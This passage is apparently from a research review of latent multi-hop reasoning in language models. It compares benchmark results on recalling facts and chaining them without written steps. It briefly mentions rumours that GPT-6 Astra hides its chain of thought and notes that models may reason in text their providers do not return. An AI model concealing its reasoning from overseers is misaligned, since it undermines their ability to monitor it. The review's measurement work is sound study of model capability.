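At six hops, the three models in the Wikidata test scored 4–29% from the prompt alone and 2–6% from memory alone. When the prompt stated the facts under their real names, they scored 36–71%. Using memory only as a backup for questions the model failed to answer from the prompt could not produce scores this high. Even if no question could be answered from both sources, the best scores would add up to only 35%.

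One explanation is that the models switch between sources along the chain, reading one fact and recalling the next. That would be mixed-source reasoning, but the test can't confirm it because every fact is available both in the prompt and in memory, so no hop requires a particular source. Real names may also be easier to keep track of than invented ones. They also bring back clues that the invented names had removed. If a chain starts from a French film, for example, a model could favour an answer that sounds French over the ends of the decoy chains.

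A stricter test would use questions that require both the prompt and the model's memory. *Shaping the Document, Not the Model* (2026), a study of how to make models accept what a document says, has such questions. The researchers plant a claim about an object in a passage, then ask questions that depend on the object without naming it. They check beforehand that the model can supply the second fact without the passage. The question about Mara's sister has the same form. Detkov and colleagues could test this by starting a chain with an invented person and continuing it through real entities.

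Memory scores are hard to compare between models because each model is scored only on the chains whose facts it knows. The range of 37–64% at two hops therefore reflects differences in the questions as well as in skill. The context condition doesn't need this filter, so the gap between context and memory also compares different sets of questions. Because the study covers only open models, it can't show whether a closed frontier model such as GPT-6 Astra would do better on the same chains.

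### Familiar names in ordinary text

*MemoReason* (Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues, 2026) tests how much real names help when the text already contains everything a model needs. It uses 100 texts, mostly the introductions of Wikipedia articles on famous subjects, with 12 questions about each. Every text also has ten versions with invented people, places, companies, dates and numbers. The replacements had to keep the text coherent. For example, if a report of 14 casualties lists nine injured and five dead, the new numbers must also add up.

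A model can use both the document and its memory on the original text, but only the document on the invented versions. The table shows accuracy on all questions, in percent. The last column gives the drop in accuracy, in percentage points, on questions that require calculation, reasoning about dates or other inference, and whose answers change with the names and numbers.

| Model | Real text | Invented text | Loss on reasoning questions |
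|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 95.7 | 92.3 | 7.8 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 93.7 | 90.3 | 8.0 |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 91.8 | 88.8 | 6.6 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 90.8 | 87.7 | 7.0 |
| Qwen3.5 35B | 89.1 | 86.3 | 6.5 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 87.3 | 85.9 | 6.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 78.3 | 76.9 | 6.6 |
| Olmo 3 7B Think | 80.9 | 75.6 | 8.1 |
| Olmo 3 7B Instruct | 69.3 | 66.4 | 7.8 |

The smallest models answered fewer questions correctly, but the loss of accuracy on reasoning questions was about the same at every size. Overall losses are smaller because the full set includes questions whose answers stay the same and questions that the text can't answer. A loss of a few points is a larger percentage increase in errors for a model that makes few mistakes. Over all questions, Claude Sonnet 4.6 made 78% more errors on the invented texts than on the real ones, and Llama 3.1 8B made 6% more.

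Memory doesn't seem to help simply by supplying the answer. If models had been answering from memory instead of the text, they should have given the real-world answers to the invented versions too, but those answers made up only 1.0–3.2% of the wrong answers to reasoning questions. Tighidet and colleagues also found no clear link between how often the replaced names occurred in Olmo 3 7B Think's training data and the size of the loss. The cause of the advantage is still unknown.

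Remembered facts can also interfere when a text contains a false statement about a familiar entity. To test this, Tighidet and colleagues replaced only some of the names and numbers. Claude Sonnet 4.6 fell to 91.9% when they replaced 80% of them and recovered to 92.3% when they replaced them all. Five of the other six models tested this way showed a similar dip, each of less than one point. Conflict with memory therefore added little to the harm caused by losing familiar names.

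These results don't isolate implicit reasoning, because the models were prompted to return only an answer but several can reason first. Extra reasoning did not remove the advantage of real names. Without them, GPT-OSS 20B lost 3.1 points overall at low reasoning effort and about 4.4 at medium and high. The advantage was much larger in the six-hop Wikidata test. Familiarity may help more when a model can't write out the steps, but the two tests differ in too many other ways to be sure.

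Yun, Kwon and Kim (2026) found a somewhat larger effect in *CRiT-QA*, with chains that run through several documents. They kept the questions from MuSiQue and rewrote the documents so that the chain led from a real entity through invented ones. The text then conflicts with whatever the model has learned about the first entity. Qwen2.5 7B fell from 35.0% to 24.8%, losing more than a quarter of its score, and Gemini 2.5 Pro fell from 59.1% to 50.9%, losing about a seventh.

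Yun and colleagues then added decoy chains that diverge from the correct one at each hop, as Tao and colleagues did with rival chains. On this full version, which still puts every fact in the prompt, four open models with 7 to 13 billion parameters scored 11–19%, compared with 30–44% for six commercial models. Answers had to match the expected wording exactly, which may lower the scores of models that phrase their answers loosely.

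### Mid-scale models on scattered facts

*Scaling Trends for Multi-Hop Contextual Reasoning in Mid-Scale Language Models* (Steele and Katz, 2026) tested whether size predicts this ability among four older open models. The models had up to 50 guesses to find a fictional person's password from a set of documents, and they could write out their reasoning. The parts of the password are close together in the text in the easier version and far apart in the harder one, for example with a child's name in one section and the year of birth in another. The documents don't show which details to combine, though the prompt gives examples of common patterns.

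Two of the models are mixtures of experts, which use only some of their parameters for each token. The table shows how many of 15 passwords each model guessed.

| Model | Parameters (used per token) | Parts close together | Parts far apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral 8×7B | 47 billion (about 12 billion) | 13 | 6 |
| Llama 3 8B | 8 billion (all) | 13 | 5 |
| Llama 2 13B | 13 billion (all) | 9 | 1 |
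| DeepSeek-V2 16B | 16 billion (about 2.4 billion) | 5 | 0 |

Total size is a poor guide to performance here, since the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 did about as well as Mixtral and better than the larger but older Llama 2. Steele and Katz suggest that the number of parameters used per token matters more. That fits DeepSeek's poor result but not Llama 2's, and the effects of size and training quality can't be separated by comparing four models from different families. Steele and Katz also estimate that the ability appears at around 50 billion parameters. They base this on their own data and a 70-billion-parameter result from earlier literature, and call the estimate highly speculative.

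The models seem to fail more at combining the facts than at finding them. In a separate check, Llama 3 8B identified 92% of the relevant entities and Llama 2 13B identified 82%. Llama 3 guessed 80% of the two-hop passwords but none of the four-hop ones, even with written reasoning. Steele and Katz also divided the work among three copies of the model, which extracted facts, proposed patterns and made guesses, then tried again after failures. This raised Llama 3's total from 5 to 12 out of 15 and Mixtral's from 6 to 8. The paper reports both gains as statistically significant, but with 15 trials, Mixtral's gain of two could easily be chance.

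## Frontier models answering from memory without written steps

In 2023, Press and colleagues measured the compositionality gap in GPT-3, a family of OpenAI models with up to 175 billion parameters. Larger models answered more single-fact and two-hop questions correctly, but single-fact accuracy improved faster, so the gap did not shrink. This suggests that larger models store more facts without getting better at combining them.

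Balesni and colleagues list this study among those that don't fully control for memorised answers and shortcuts. Both increase the number of correct answers, so a stricter test would probably have found a larger gap, and perhaps a different trend with model size. They describe the evidence before their own work as mixed and hard to interpret.

### Countries and years as bridges

In 2024, Yang and colleagues built a stricter set of questions called SOCRATES. In one question, the model must name the country that hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. She was born in 1984, when the Games were in Los Angeles. But Johansson is American and many web pages mention her alongside the United States, so a model could give the right country without working out the year. The filter for entities that appear together is meant to remove such cases. Outsiders can't search the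 training text of most deployed models, so for those models the filter can only estimate which entities appear together in that text.

Yang and colleagues report "latent composability", which is 100% minus the compositionality gap. The best models reached 80% when the bridge entity was a country but only 5% when it was a year.

One possible reason is that text about a country repeats the same few facts, such as its capital and currency, while a year is connected to thousands of unrelated events. Whatever the cause, an average score depends heavily on the mix of questions. A model will look much better at silent reasoning on a test that mostly uses birthplaces than on one that mostly uses birth years.

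### Reading the answer from the first word

Hagendorff and Fabi (2025), in *Beyond Chains of Thought*, used another method to stop models from writing out steps. Each prompt contains a small puzzle whose answer determines the language of the reply. For example, the model should reply in German if 4 + 7 is greater than 2 + 5, and in English if it is smaller. The prompt then gives an unrelated task, such as explaining photosynthesis. The language of the first word shows the model's answer to the puzzle.

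The correct language is never English, so a model also has to overcome its tendency to reply in English, the language of the prompts. The eight categories, which range from arithmetic to moral judgement, have 250 puzzles each, and each puzzle appears in two orders, for a total of 4,000 items.

Some of these questions are mixed-source. In one, the model must remember that sound travels faster in solids than in gases, then apply a rule in the prompt that links this fact to a language. Others, such as the sums, need calculation more than knowledge. The table shows percentage scores for 13 of the 18 models.

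| Model | Weights | Correct language |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | Closed | 74.8 |
| Grok-2 | Closed at the time | 67.2 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | Open | 65.6 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | Open | 65.4 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | Open | 64.9 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Closed | 61.4 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Open | 58.0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Closed | 54.2 |
| GPT-4o mini | Closed | 39.9 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | Closed | 34.3 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | Closed | 28.6 |
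| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Closed | 21.7 |
| Llama 4 Scout | Open | 11.5 |

The large open models did better than several closed ones. GPT-4.5 scored highest, but about half of its lead over Grok-2 came from puzzles about what other people believe. GPT-4.5 solved 94.6% of those, and the next best model solved 65.2%.

The low scores are weaker evidence about reasoning than they seem. A model that picked one of the two languages at random would score about 50%, so a model at 11.5% must usually have replied in English regardless of the puzzle. Hagendorff and Fabi also ran 800 items in which English was correct, and the models averaged 86.5%. A model that always replied in English would have scored 100% on those items, but Hagendorff and Fabi take the result as a sign that shortcuts played little part.

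If a model ignored the puzzles, its scores on the two tests would add up to about 100%. The 13 models in the table average about 50% on the main test, and adding the 86.5% from the other test gives roughly 136%. So on the whole the models responded to the puzzles, though many also leaned towards English.

The two Llama 3.1 models scored almost identically despite their difference in size. Hagendorff and Fabi suggest that the number of parameters used per token matters more than the total, as Steele and Katz suggested for the password test. Hagendorff and Fabi's own results offer little support for this, since Llama 4 Maverick and Llama 4 Scout both use 17 billion parameters per token, yet one scored 64.9% and the other 11.5%. Their paper also lists Qwen2.5-72B among the models that use only some of their parameters, but it uses all of them.

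A follow-up test used sums with larger and larger numbers. Each prompt gave a wrong total and told the model to reply in English if the total was right and in another language otherwise. A model could therefore be correct every time by switching language, without doing any arithmetic. Llama 3.1 405B lost 48 points as the numbers grew, which suggests that it had been doing the easier sums. GPT-4o mini averaged 85.8% and lost only 9.9 points, and Hagendorff and Fabi suspect that it used a shortcut. GPT-4.5 averaged 95.4% and lost 5.9 points, which they credit to real ability, but always switching language would produce much the same pattern.

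### Chains that no text is likely to contain

Greenblatt's January 2026 questions rely almost entirely on memory. Most begin with a fact whose answer is a whole number, such as an atomic number, the age at which someone died, or a state's number of seats in the US House of Representatives. That number is then used to identify something else, such as a chemical element, the state that joined the union in that position, or the winner of an Oscar or Nobel Prize in a certain year. One two-hop question is "What element has atomic number (the age at which Tesla died)?" Tesla died at 86, and element 86 is radon.

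Greenblatt might add a third hop by asking for an Oscar winner's birth year or a state's flower. For example, a model must recall that Michael Faraday died at 75, add 1900, recall who won Best Actor for a film released in 1975, and give the year he was born. Greenblatt counts the three lookups as hops but not the addition.

These combinations are so arbitrary that a model is unlikely to have seen the answers. Few texts connect Faraday's age with the Oscars, for example. A model is more likely to have seen the answers to some of the two-hop questions. One asks for the motto of the 35th state to join the union, and an encyclopedia article about West Virginia may well say that it was the 35th state and give its motto. The filter used by Yang and colleagues is meant to exclude questions like that.

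Guessing scores less than 5%, and Claude Haiku 3.5, a small closed model, did very poorly even at two hops. Greenblatt also checked that the questions were answerable, and Claude Opus 4.5 got 99.7% of the single facts right and 96.8% of the full questions right when it could reason in writing. Nearly all its failures without written steps must therefore come from combining the facts. A weaker model such as GPT-4 may also have failed because it didn't know some of the facts.

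The table gives accuracy in percent. The last column shows what three-hop accuracy would be if each join were as likely to succeed as the one in a two-hop question. This is the same simple model applied to the Wikidata chains.

| Model | Two hops | Three hops | Three hops, predicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 60 | 34 | 36 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 31 | 7 | 10 |
| GPT-4 | 9.7 | 3.9 | 1 |

The scores for Gemini 3 Pro and Opus 4 come from prompts that included a count from 1 to 300 after the question. Without the count, Gemini scored 46% and 18%, and Opus scored 17% and 5%. GPT-4 could have reached its three-hop score by guessing.

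For Gemini and Opus, the prediction is close at three hops but fails at four. The predicted four-hop accuracy for Gemini 3 Pro is about 22%, but every model Greenblatt tested was at or near chance. The models may run out of layers, as the results on the Wikidata chains also suggested. The four-hop questions also use awkward facts in the middle of the chain. For example, one requires the model to find the day of the month on which a Nobel laureate was born and then name the element with that atomic number.

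Gemini's 60% is more impressive because the bridges in these questions are mostly numbers, which seem to be an especially hard kind of bridge. The models that Yang and colleagues tested in 2024 combined only 5% of the fact pairs they knew when the bridge was a year. The two tests differ in more than their dates, but the change is still large.

Gemini's score is also within the 37–64% range that Detkov and colleagues measured at two hops for three open models, but this doesn't show that the open models do as well as Gemini. Each open model was tested only on facts it knew, and the chains went through directors, founders and other entities that may be easier to use as bridges. A fair comparison would give all the models the same questions.

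### When reasoning can't be switched off

Gemini 3 Pro has no setting that turns its reasoning off. Greenblatt worked around this by writing the beginning of the model's reply so that it would continue straight to the answer. He also put 20 solved examples in the prompt, which made reasoning much rarer, and marked any reply that included reasoning as wrong. He sent his requests through OpenRouter, a service that forwards them to other companies' models, so the model could have reasoned without OpenRouter returning the text.

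Greenblatt estimates a bit less than a 10% chance that this seriously inflated Gemini's score. He limited replies to 20 tokens, which left little room for reasoning, and a much higher limit barely changed the results. Gemini also failed at four hops, where hidden written reasoning should have helped a lot. The workaround could also have lowered its score, because such prompts are rare in ordinary use.

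### The same facts in a table

Greenblatt then gave Opus 4.5 all the facts it needed in the prompt, with a table for each hop, such as a list of years with the physicist who won the Nobel Prize in each. With repeated copies of the question and tables, Opus 4.5 answered every two-hop and three-hop question correctly, and more than 75% of the four-hop ones.

When answering from memory, Opus 4.5 did worse than Opus 4, so its two-hop accuracy was below 31%, even though it could recall almost all of the individual facts. The open models in the Wikidata test also did worse with facts from memory than with facts in the prompt. Without written steps, both kinds of model seem to find it harder to recall facts than to look them up in the prompt.

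With a table, each step only requires finding matching text, which newer models have largely mastered. In *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT time horizon*, GPT-5.5 scored 63% on a similar lookup test, while GPT-6 Astra scored 100%, even on ten-hop questions.

### How well known the facts are

A model can know a fact when asked directly and still fail to use it in the middle of a chain. Greenblatt tested whether models do better with better-known facts by keeping only the two-hop questions he expected to use them. He kept questions that ended with an element or with a state's place in the order of joining the union, and left out those about award winners.

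Opus 4 improved from 31% to 52%. Gemini 3 Pro fell from 60% to 53%, which is strange if the facts were easier. Greenblatt tentatively suggests that Gemini is unusually good at remembering award winners, so removing them took away its advantage. The change also altered the solved examples in the prompt, which may have affected Gemini.

Gemini scored almost twice as high as Opus 4 on the full set, but the two scored about the same on the better-known facts. The difference may therefore come more from how readily each model recalls particular facts than from how well it combines them. The compositionality gap wouldn't show this, because it is calculated as if a model knew every fact it can state equally well. The same problem affects comparisons with small open models, which probably know many facts less well than frontier models do, even when they can state them.

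### Adding facts and chaining them

A model can look up the two numbers in a sum separately and add them at the end, whereas in a chain it can't start the second lookup until it has finished the first. In January 2023 the researcher Leo Gao predicted that models would still struggle to combine facts without written reasoning. One of his test questions asked for the sum of uranium's atomic number and the age at which the mathematician Leonhard Euler died. Three years later, Greenblatt found that Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro both answered this question correctly in all 128 attempts.

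He also wrote a larger set of similar sums, and then a harder set that adds one lookup by asking for the element whose atomic number equals the sum. These are the best scores he reports for each model, in percent.

| Question | Claude Opus 4.5 | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Add two facts | 85.7 | 89.0 |
| Add two facts, then name the element | 7.3 | 36.0 |

Naming an element from its atomic number is easy on its own, so the difficulty must come from doing it after the sum. Addition errors can't explain much of the loss, because the models got the exact total wrong in only 11–14% of the easier questions, although those questions used a slightly different mix of facts.

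Approximate answers are also less useful in chains. When Greenblatt had Gemini 3 Pro add six numerical facts, 75% of its answers were within 10 of the correct total, and the typical total was 288. That is a respectable estimate for a sum, but in a chain that uses an atomic number to identify an element, an error of one would give the wrong element.

A model's accuracy on one question, even over many attempts, can be a misleading guide to its accuracy on similar questions. Gao's harder question asked for the element whose atomic number is Euler's age at death plus the number of faces on a cube. Gemini 3 Pro got it right 80% of the time but scored only 36.0% on the full set of such questions. Opus 4.5 got it wrong in all 128 attempts but scored 7.3% on the set.

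### GPT-6 Astra with fewer and fewer hops

In September 2026, Subramani published results from 24 prompts he or she wrote and ran on two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol. Each model received 22 of the prompts 20 times and the other two 50 times, for a total of 540 samples per model. Sol is a natural comparison because OpenAI also compared Astra with it in its launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*.

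The most useful questions form a series in which each one starts further along the same chain. The longest starts with Albert Einstein. The model must work out:

1. the city where he was born
2. the longest river that flows through it
3. the national capital farthest downstream on that river
4. the inventor whose name is on the capital's international airport
5. the number of letters in the inventor's surname
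6. the element with that atomic number

Subramani then replaced Einstein's birthplace with Ulm, the river with the Danube, and the capital with Belgrade to reduce the number of steps. The table shows accuracy in percent.

| The question starts from | Steps left | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol | Samples per model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Einstein | 6 | 20 | 0 | 20 |
| Ulm | 5 | 62 | 4 | 50 |
| The Danube | 4 | 70 | 0 | 50 |
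| Belgrade | 3 | 100 | 30 | 20 |

Astra's accuracy rose each time Subramani removed a step. The largest gain came from replacing "Einstein's birthplace" with the name of the city, which is surprising because his birthplace is well known. The main obstacle is probably the extra step before the rest of the chain, rather than the obscurity of the fact.

The step from Ulm to the Danube made little difference. With 50 samples each, chance could explain the gap between 62% and 70%. Many texts mention Ulm together with the Danube, so Astra may hardly have needed a separate step, much as "17th US president" is almost another name for Andrew Johnson.

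Astra could also have skipped part of the chain. Few international airports are named after inventors, so that clue and a hint of central Europe might be enough to identify the right one. The clue can't have been enough by itself, because the Einstein question contains the same clue about the airport and Astra usually got it wrong.

The lowest scores may include some lucky guesses. Most surnames have between four and ten letters, which leaves about seven likely elements. Picking one of them at random would be right about 14% of the time, so Astra's four correct answers out of 20 on the Einstein question and Sol's six out of 20 on the Belgrade question are weak evidence that either model followed the whole chain. Guessing can't explain Astra's results on the other three questions.

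A longer chain didn't always make a question harder. Subramani asked for the most famous physicist whose first name starts with the same three letters as the grain used to make sake. Astra was right every time and Sol never was. A longer version replaced "sake" with a description of it as the national drink of the country whose flag is a red disc on a white field. Astra still got 20 out of 20, and Sol got one. The flag, the country, the drink and the grain are all closely associated, so Astra may have reached rice without taking each step.

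Subramani estimates that Astra's limit is around four or five hops when at least one fact is fairly rare, compared with two or three for Sol. Subramani acknowledges that the hop labels in the post's charts may be off by one, and the post gives no error bars. Astra did at least as well as Sol on all 24 prompts, which Subramani chose. The repeated samples show how consistently a model answers a particular question, but not how it would do on a representative set.

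Memorized answers are less of a concern than hidden reasoning, because Subramani wrote many of the questions for this test. The models were told to give the answer as their first token. OpenAI's system reported zero reasoning tokens for every sample, and no reasoning appeared in the replies. Astra also failed questions that it would probably have solved with written steps. However, outsiders can't inspect the model to confirm OpenAI's token count.

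The results also don't explain why Astra is so much better than Sol. The two models may differ in size, training data and design, any of which could matter. Subramani suspects that looped layers are the reason. Raschka discusses looped layers, along with rumours that Astra hides its chain of thought. Newer models aren't always better at this, since Opus 4.5 did worse than Opus 4 on Greenblatt's chains.

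Subramani suggests that others try more models. Running 24 prompts 20 times each on an open model would produce only 480 one-word replies. That would be too few to measure the gap between open and frontier models precisely, but enough to show whether any open model can get from the Danube to the right element.

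## What written reasoning restores, and questions that do not name their steps

Most of the results so far come from models that had to answer without writing out their reasoning. When the same models write out their steps, some failures disappear and others remain. This helps to identify whether a model lacks a fact, fails to combine facts it knows, or fails to recognize which facts the question needs.

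### One question, three failures

Suppose the prompt says that Mara's sister works at the Prado, and the question is "Which language would help her most at work?" To answer this hidden-step question, a model must recall that the Prado is in Spain and that most people there speak Spanish. It could go wrong in three ways:

- It doesn't know where the Prado is, and guesses Italian because Italy has many famous museums.
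- It knows both facts and the question leads it to them, but it can't join them before it has to answer.
- It never looks up the museum's location. It answers "English" because English is useful in most jobs, although it could easily have said where the Prado is.

A tester could tell these three problems apart by asking for each fact separately, then asking a version of the question that names the steps, such as "What is the main language of the country where Mara's sister works?" The table shows the expected results for a model with only one of the problems.

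| Test | Missing fact | Failure to join | Failure to see the steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each fact separately | Wrong | Right | Right |
| Steps named, answer only | Wrong | Wrong | Right |
| Steps named, written reasoning | Wrong | Right | Right |
| Original question, written reasoning | Wrong | Right | Often wrong |

The last entry is uncertain because a model that starts writing about the Prado may happen to mention Spain and use that to reach the answer. Each study below runs some of the four tests, but none runs all four on the same questions.

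### Four hops with every step named

*Omanic* (Gu, Tong and colleagues, 2026) compares answers with and without written reasoning on 967 four-hop questions checked by human reviewers. The questions extend two-hop MuSiQue questions with facts from Wikidata, and each has at least one hop that is a calculation. In one example, the model must find the country of the author of *Candida* (George Bernard Shaw, Ireland), calculate how many three-person committees can be formed from seven candidates (35), and name the party that began in that country that many years before 1968 (Fine Gael, in 1933).

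The wording names every step, so identifying the steps shouldn't be the main difficulty. Each question has four options, so guessing would score 25%. The table gives accuracy in percent for some of the models.

| Model | Parameters | Answer only | Written reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 8 billion | 25.2 | 42.5 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 7 billion | 30.5 | 46.9 |
| Qwen3 8B | 8 billion | 25.7 | 56.4 |
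| Llama 3.3 70B | 70 billion | 40.0 | 59.6 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 72 billion | 42.2 | 60.8 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 671 billion | 43.3 | 70.9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | Undisclosed | 44.9 | 72.6 |
| GPT-5.4 | Undisclosed | 49.2 | 70.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Undisclosed | 55.4 | 73.1 |

The paper's headline result is that the best models reach only 73.11%, which is Claude Sonnet 4.6's score. However, its appendix lists a higher score of 76.95% for the older Claude Opus 4.1.

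Without written steps, two of the three small open models scored at chance. Written reasoning helped all three, but Llama 3 8B with written reasoning still did worse than GPT-5.4 without it. The largest open model, DeepSeek-V3.2, did much better. It scored within six points of GPT-5.4 when both gave only an answer, and matched it when both wrote out their reasoning.

The small models' scores partly reflect how the researchers chose the questions. They discarded any generated question that at least two of four small open models, including Qwen3 8B, answered correctly. The reviewed questions seem to have gone through the same filter, which would lower small models' scores compared with an unfiltered set.

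Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 611 tokens on average when told to return only an answer, so its answer-only scores often include written reasoning. GPT-5.4 averaged 13 tokens and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite 10, so their scores are better evidence about implicit reasoning, unless these models also reasoned in text that their companies don't return.

Training a model to reason at length can help even when its size stays the same. DeepSeek trained a 70-billion-parameter Llama on reasoning text from the much larger DeepSeek-R1. The resulting model scored 72.7% with written reasoning, 13 points higher than Llama 3.3 70B. The training probably taught it little about Irish political parties, so some of Llama 3.3 70B's errors must have come from using its knowledge badly.

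Fine-tuning Qwen3 8B on 10,296 similar machine-generated questions raised its multiple-choice score without written reasoning from 25.7% to 53.6%. But when the model had to produce the answer itself, the share of exact matches rose only from 9.3% to 11.0%. Written reasoning without fine-tuning raised that share to 21.8%. The fine-tuned model had probably learned more about which options tend to be right than about how to join facts.

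### What writing can't supply

Gu and colleagues also asked models the four single-hop questions separately and sorted the full questions by how many of the four the model got wrong. When a model got all four right, its accuracy on the full questions was about 60% without written steps and 21.9 points higher with them. The compositionality gap therefore fell from about 40% to about 18%. The benefit shrank with each single-hop error, and at three errors written reasoning lowered accuracy by 0.7 points.

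Guessing makes the gap look smaller than it is. With four options, a model that joined the facts in 47% of cases and guessed in the rest would be expected to score 60%. By the same estimate, written reasoning raises the share of cases in which the facts are joined to 76%, which means it fixed just over half of the failures to join known facts.

A small model that knows fewer facts will much less often know all the facts a question needs. If a question needs four facts, and knowing one is independent of knowing another, a model that knows 95% of the facts will know all four for 81% of the questions. A model that knows 70% will know all four for only 24%. Written reasoning should therefore help small models less.

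The gains in the table don't neatly fit this. The three small models gained between 16 and 31 points, while GPT-5.4 gained 22 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite 28. The small models started near chance, so they had more room to improve, but they still finished lower. Missing facts are a likely reason, but the published breakdowns by number of errors cover only closed models, so they can't confirm it.

The models did worst on the fourth and last hop. Without written reasoning, they got it wrong 33.0% of the time when they had to build on their own earlier answers, and 28.3% of the time when the researchers supplied the correct ones. Most of these errors therefore come from questions that are hard in themselves, and only 4.7 points come from carrying an earlier mistake forward, although Gu and colleagues describe errors as growing along the chain.

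### One and two hops in medicine

Specialist knowledge should make missing facts a bigger problem. Kim, Abdulle and Wu (2025), in *BioHopR*, took 2,494 one-hop and 7,633 two-hop questions from a database of drugs, diseases, proteins and symptoms. A one-hop question asks for a disease that a given drug treats. A two-hop question gives a side effect instead, and the model must name a disease treated by some drug that causes it. The questions have 37 correct answers on average, and the model has to give one. These are the percentages of replies that matched a listed answer:

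| Model | One hop | Two hops |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.12 | 0.05 |
| HuatuoGPT-o1 70B | 0.16 | 0.00 |
| UltraMedical 8B | 13.75 | 5.21 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 26.38 | 9.47 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 25.58 | 9.58 |
| GPT-4o mini | 28.11 | 14.57 |
| GPT-4o | 32.88 | 14.57 |
| o3-mini | 37.93 | 14.57 |

The three closed models, at the bottom, have identical two-hop scores, which is hard to believe. GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini also have the same scores, to two decimal places, in each of the 12 two-hop categories, although their one-hop scores differ. A mistake in processing the results seems more likely than the paper's suggestion that the models share some capability.

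The near-zero scores are also suspect. HuatuoGPT-o1 70B, a medical model trained to reason in writing, opened its replies with phrases such as "Alright, let's think about this", and the scoring treated that text as the answer. Missing knowledge alone doesn't explain the near-zero score of Llama 3.1 8B, since UltraMedical, a medical model based on Llama 3.1, scored 13.75%.

Among the other three open models, the 70-billion-parameter Llamas gave about twice as many correct one-hop answers as UltraMedical 8B, but all three models' two-hop scores were 36–38% of their one-hop scores. The larger models therefore lost about the same share of their accuracy at the second hop as the smaller one, much like the GPT-3 models that Press and colleagues tested. The comparison is rough because a two-hop question often has several possible bridges, so a model can answer it without knowledge of the particular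 drug in the matching one-hop question.

### Questions that leave out the steps

The questions in *BioHopR* and *Omanic* name the steps needed to reach the answer. Geva and colleagues built StrategyQA, the set that includes the question about Aristotle's laptop, because earlier multi-hop questions also named their steps. It has 2,780 yes/no questions, such as whether a microwave can melt a Toyota Prius battery. To answer that one, a model must infer that it needs the type of battery, its material, the material's melting point and the temperature a microwave can reach.

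The researchers gave each crowd worker a Wikipedia term and a yes or no answer, and asked for a question that fit both. They rejected questions that were too easy for a set of existing models. Other workers then broke each question into steps and matched the steps to Wikipedia passages.

Some of the workers' first attempts illustrate the third kind of failure. The Aristotle question can be answered by comparing the date of his death with the date of the laptop's invention. Listing everything he used and checking for a laptop would not work, because no source has such a list. A model could have the ability to recall and compare both dates, yet still try to retrieve the list.

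People answered 87% of the questions correctly, and the best system in the paper answered about 66% correctly. Since guessing would score 50%, the system may have worked out only about a third of the answers. That system is long out of date, but the paper's breakdowns of the questions into steps are still useful. A tester could use them to write a version of each question that names its steps, then give the same model both the original and the new version.

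### Olympic hosts and their leaders

A question can also count as implicit when it leaves out only a date. *Harnessing Temporal Databases for Systematic Evaluation of Factual Time-Sensitive Question-Answering in LLMs* (Kim, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduced the TDBench benchmark. One of its questions is who was president of the host country during the 1988 Summer Olympics. By StrategyQA's rule of thumb, this question is mostly explicit, since it mentions the host country and the president. The harder version replaces "1988 Summer Olympics" with "24th Summer Olympics", so the model must work out which Games those were, then find the host country and date, and then name the president.

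For the harder version, the researchers measured how often a model got one step right and the next one wrong. After identifying the Games, GPT-4o got the host or date wrong 26.3% of the time and Llama 3.1 70B 38.2%. Once they had those right, they named the wrong leader only 0.0% and 4.5% of the time, respectively. Granite 3.1 8B showed the opposite pattern, with error rates of 10.3% on the host or date and 77.8% on the leader. The paper calls these failures at the first and second hop, but by its own formula they are errors in the second and third lookups.

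Granite's errors could come from not knowing the leaders or from failing to use what it knew, and these rates don't show which. They also exclude mistakes in identifying the Games. GPT-3.5 had error rates below 9% at both later steps but answered only 33.8% of the questions correctly, so it must have failed mostly at the first step, identifying the Games.

GPT-4o gave the right final answer 90.4% of the time, more often than its 26.3% error rate at the middle step should allow. Either it often named the right leader after getting the host or date wrong, or the automatic scoring marked some correct steps as errors.

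Written reasoning helped most of the models on TDBench's multi-hop questions. The original prompt already asked for some, telling the models to state the dates they relied on. Also asking for step-by-step reasoning raised Granite 3.1 8B from 50.5% to 70.2%, Llama 3.1 70B from 83.8% to 92.9% and GPT-4 from 67.2% to 92.4%. Mixtral 8×7B fell from 72.7% to 67.2%, and GPT-3.5 from 63.1% to 39.4%. Adding Wikipedia passages to the prompt cut GPT-4's score to 35.4%, which Kim and colleagues attribute to passages on the right subject but about the wrong period.

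### Finding the path

*Demystifying Deep Search* (Song, Liu and colleagues, 2026) presents WebDetective, a test in which the main difficulty is working out which facts lead to the answer. One question, about an Australian footballer, is "Who is the father of Kane Cornes?" An ordinary multi-hop test would instead ask for "the husband of the stepmother of the brother of Kane Cornes", which tells the model what to look up at each step.

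The models search a copy of Wikipedia in which the researchers have hidden the direct answer. From Kane's page, a model can find his brother Chad, then Chad's stepmother Nicole, and then her husband Graham. It must also infer that Graham is probably Kane's father, which isn't certain because brothers can have different fathers. The models can reason in writing throughout and make up to 40 searches or page visits.

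Song and colleagues record which facts each model found, then ask it directly for any it missed. This shows how often the model had every fact it needed, from the pages or from memory. In their forget test, the model gets the question again with only the useful pages it had visited. If those pages lack some of the facts, the question is mixed-source, and the model must supply the missing facts from memory, having already shown that it knows them. All figures in the table are percentages.

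| Model | Correct answers | Had every fact | Failure rate on the forget test |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3-Pro | 56.0 | 71.0 | 21.8 |
| GPT-5 | 50.5 | 79.0 | 17.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 44.5 | 74.0 | 27.0 |
| GLM-4.5 (355 billion) | 33.5 | 63.5 | 26.0 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 24.0 | 16.0 | 100.0 |
| Qwen3 235B | 21.5 | 72.5 | 63.5 |
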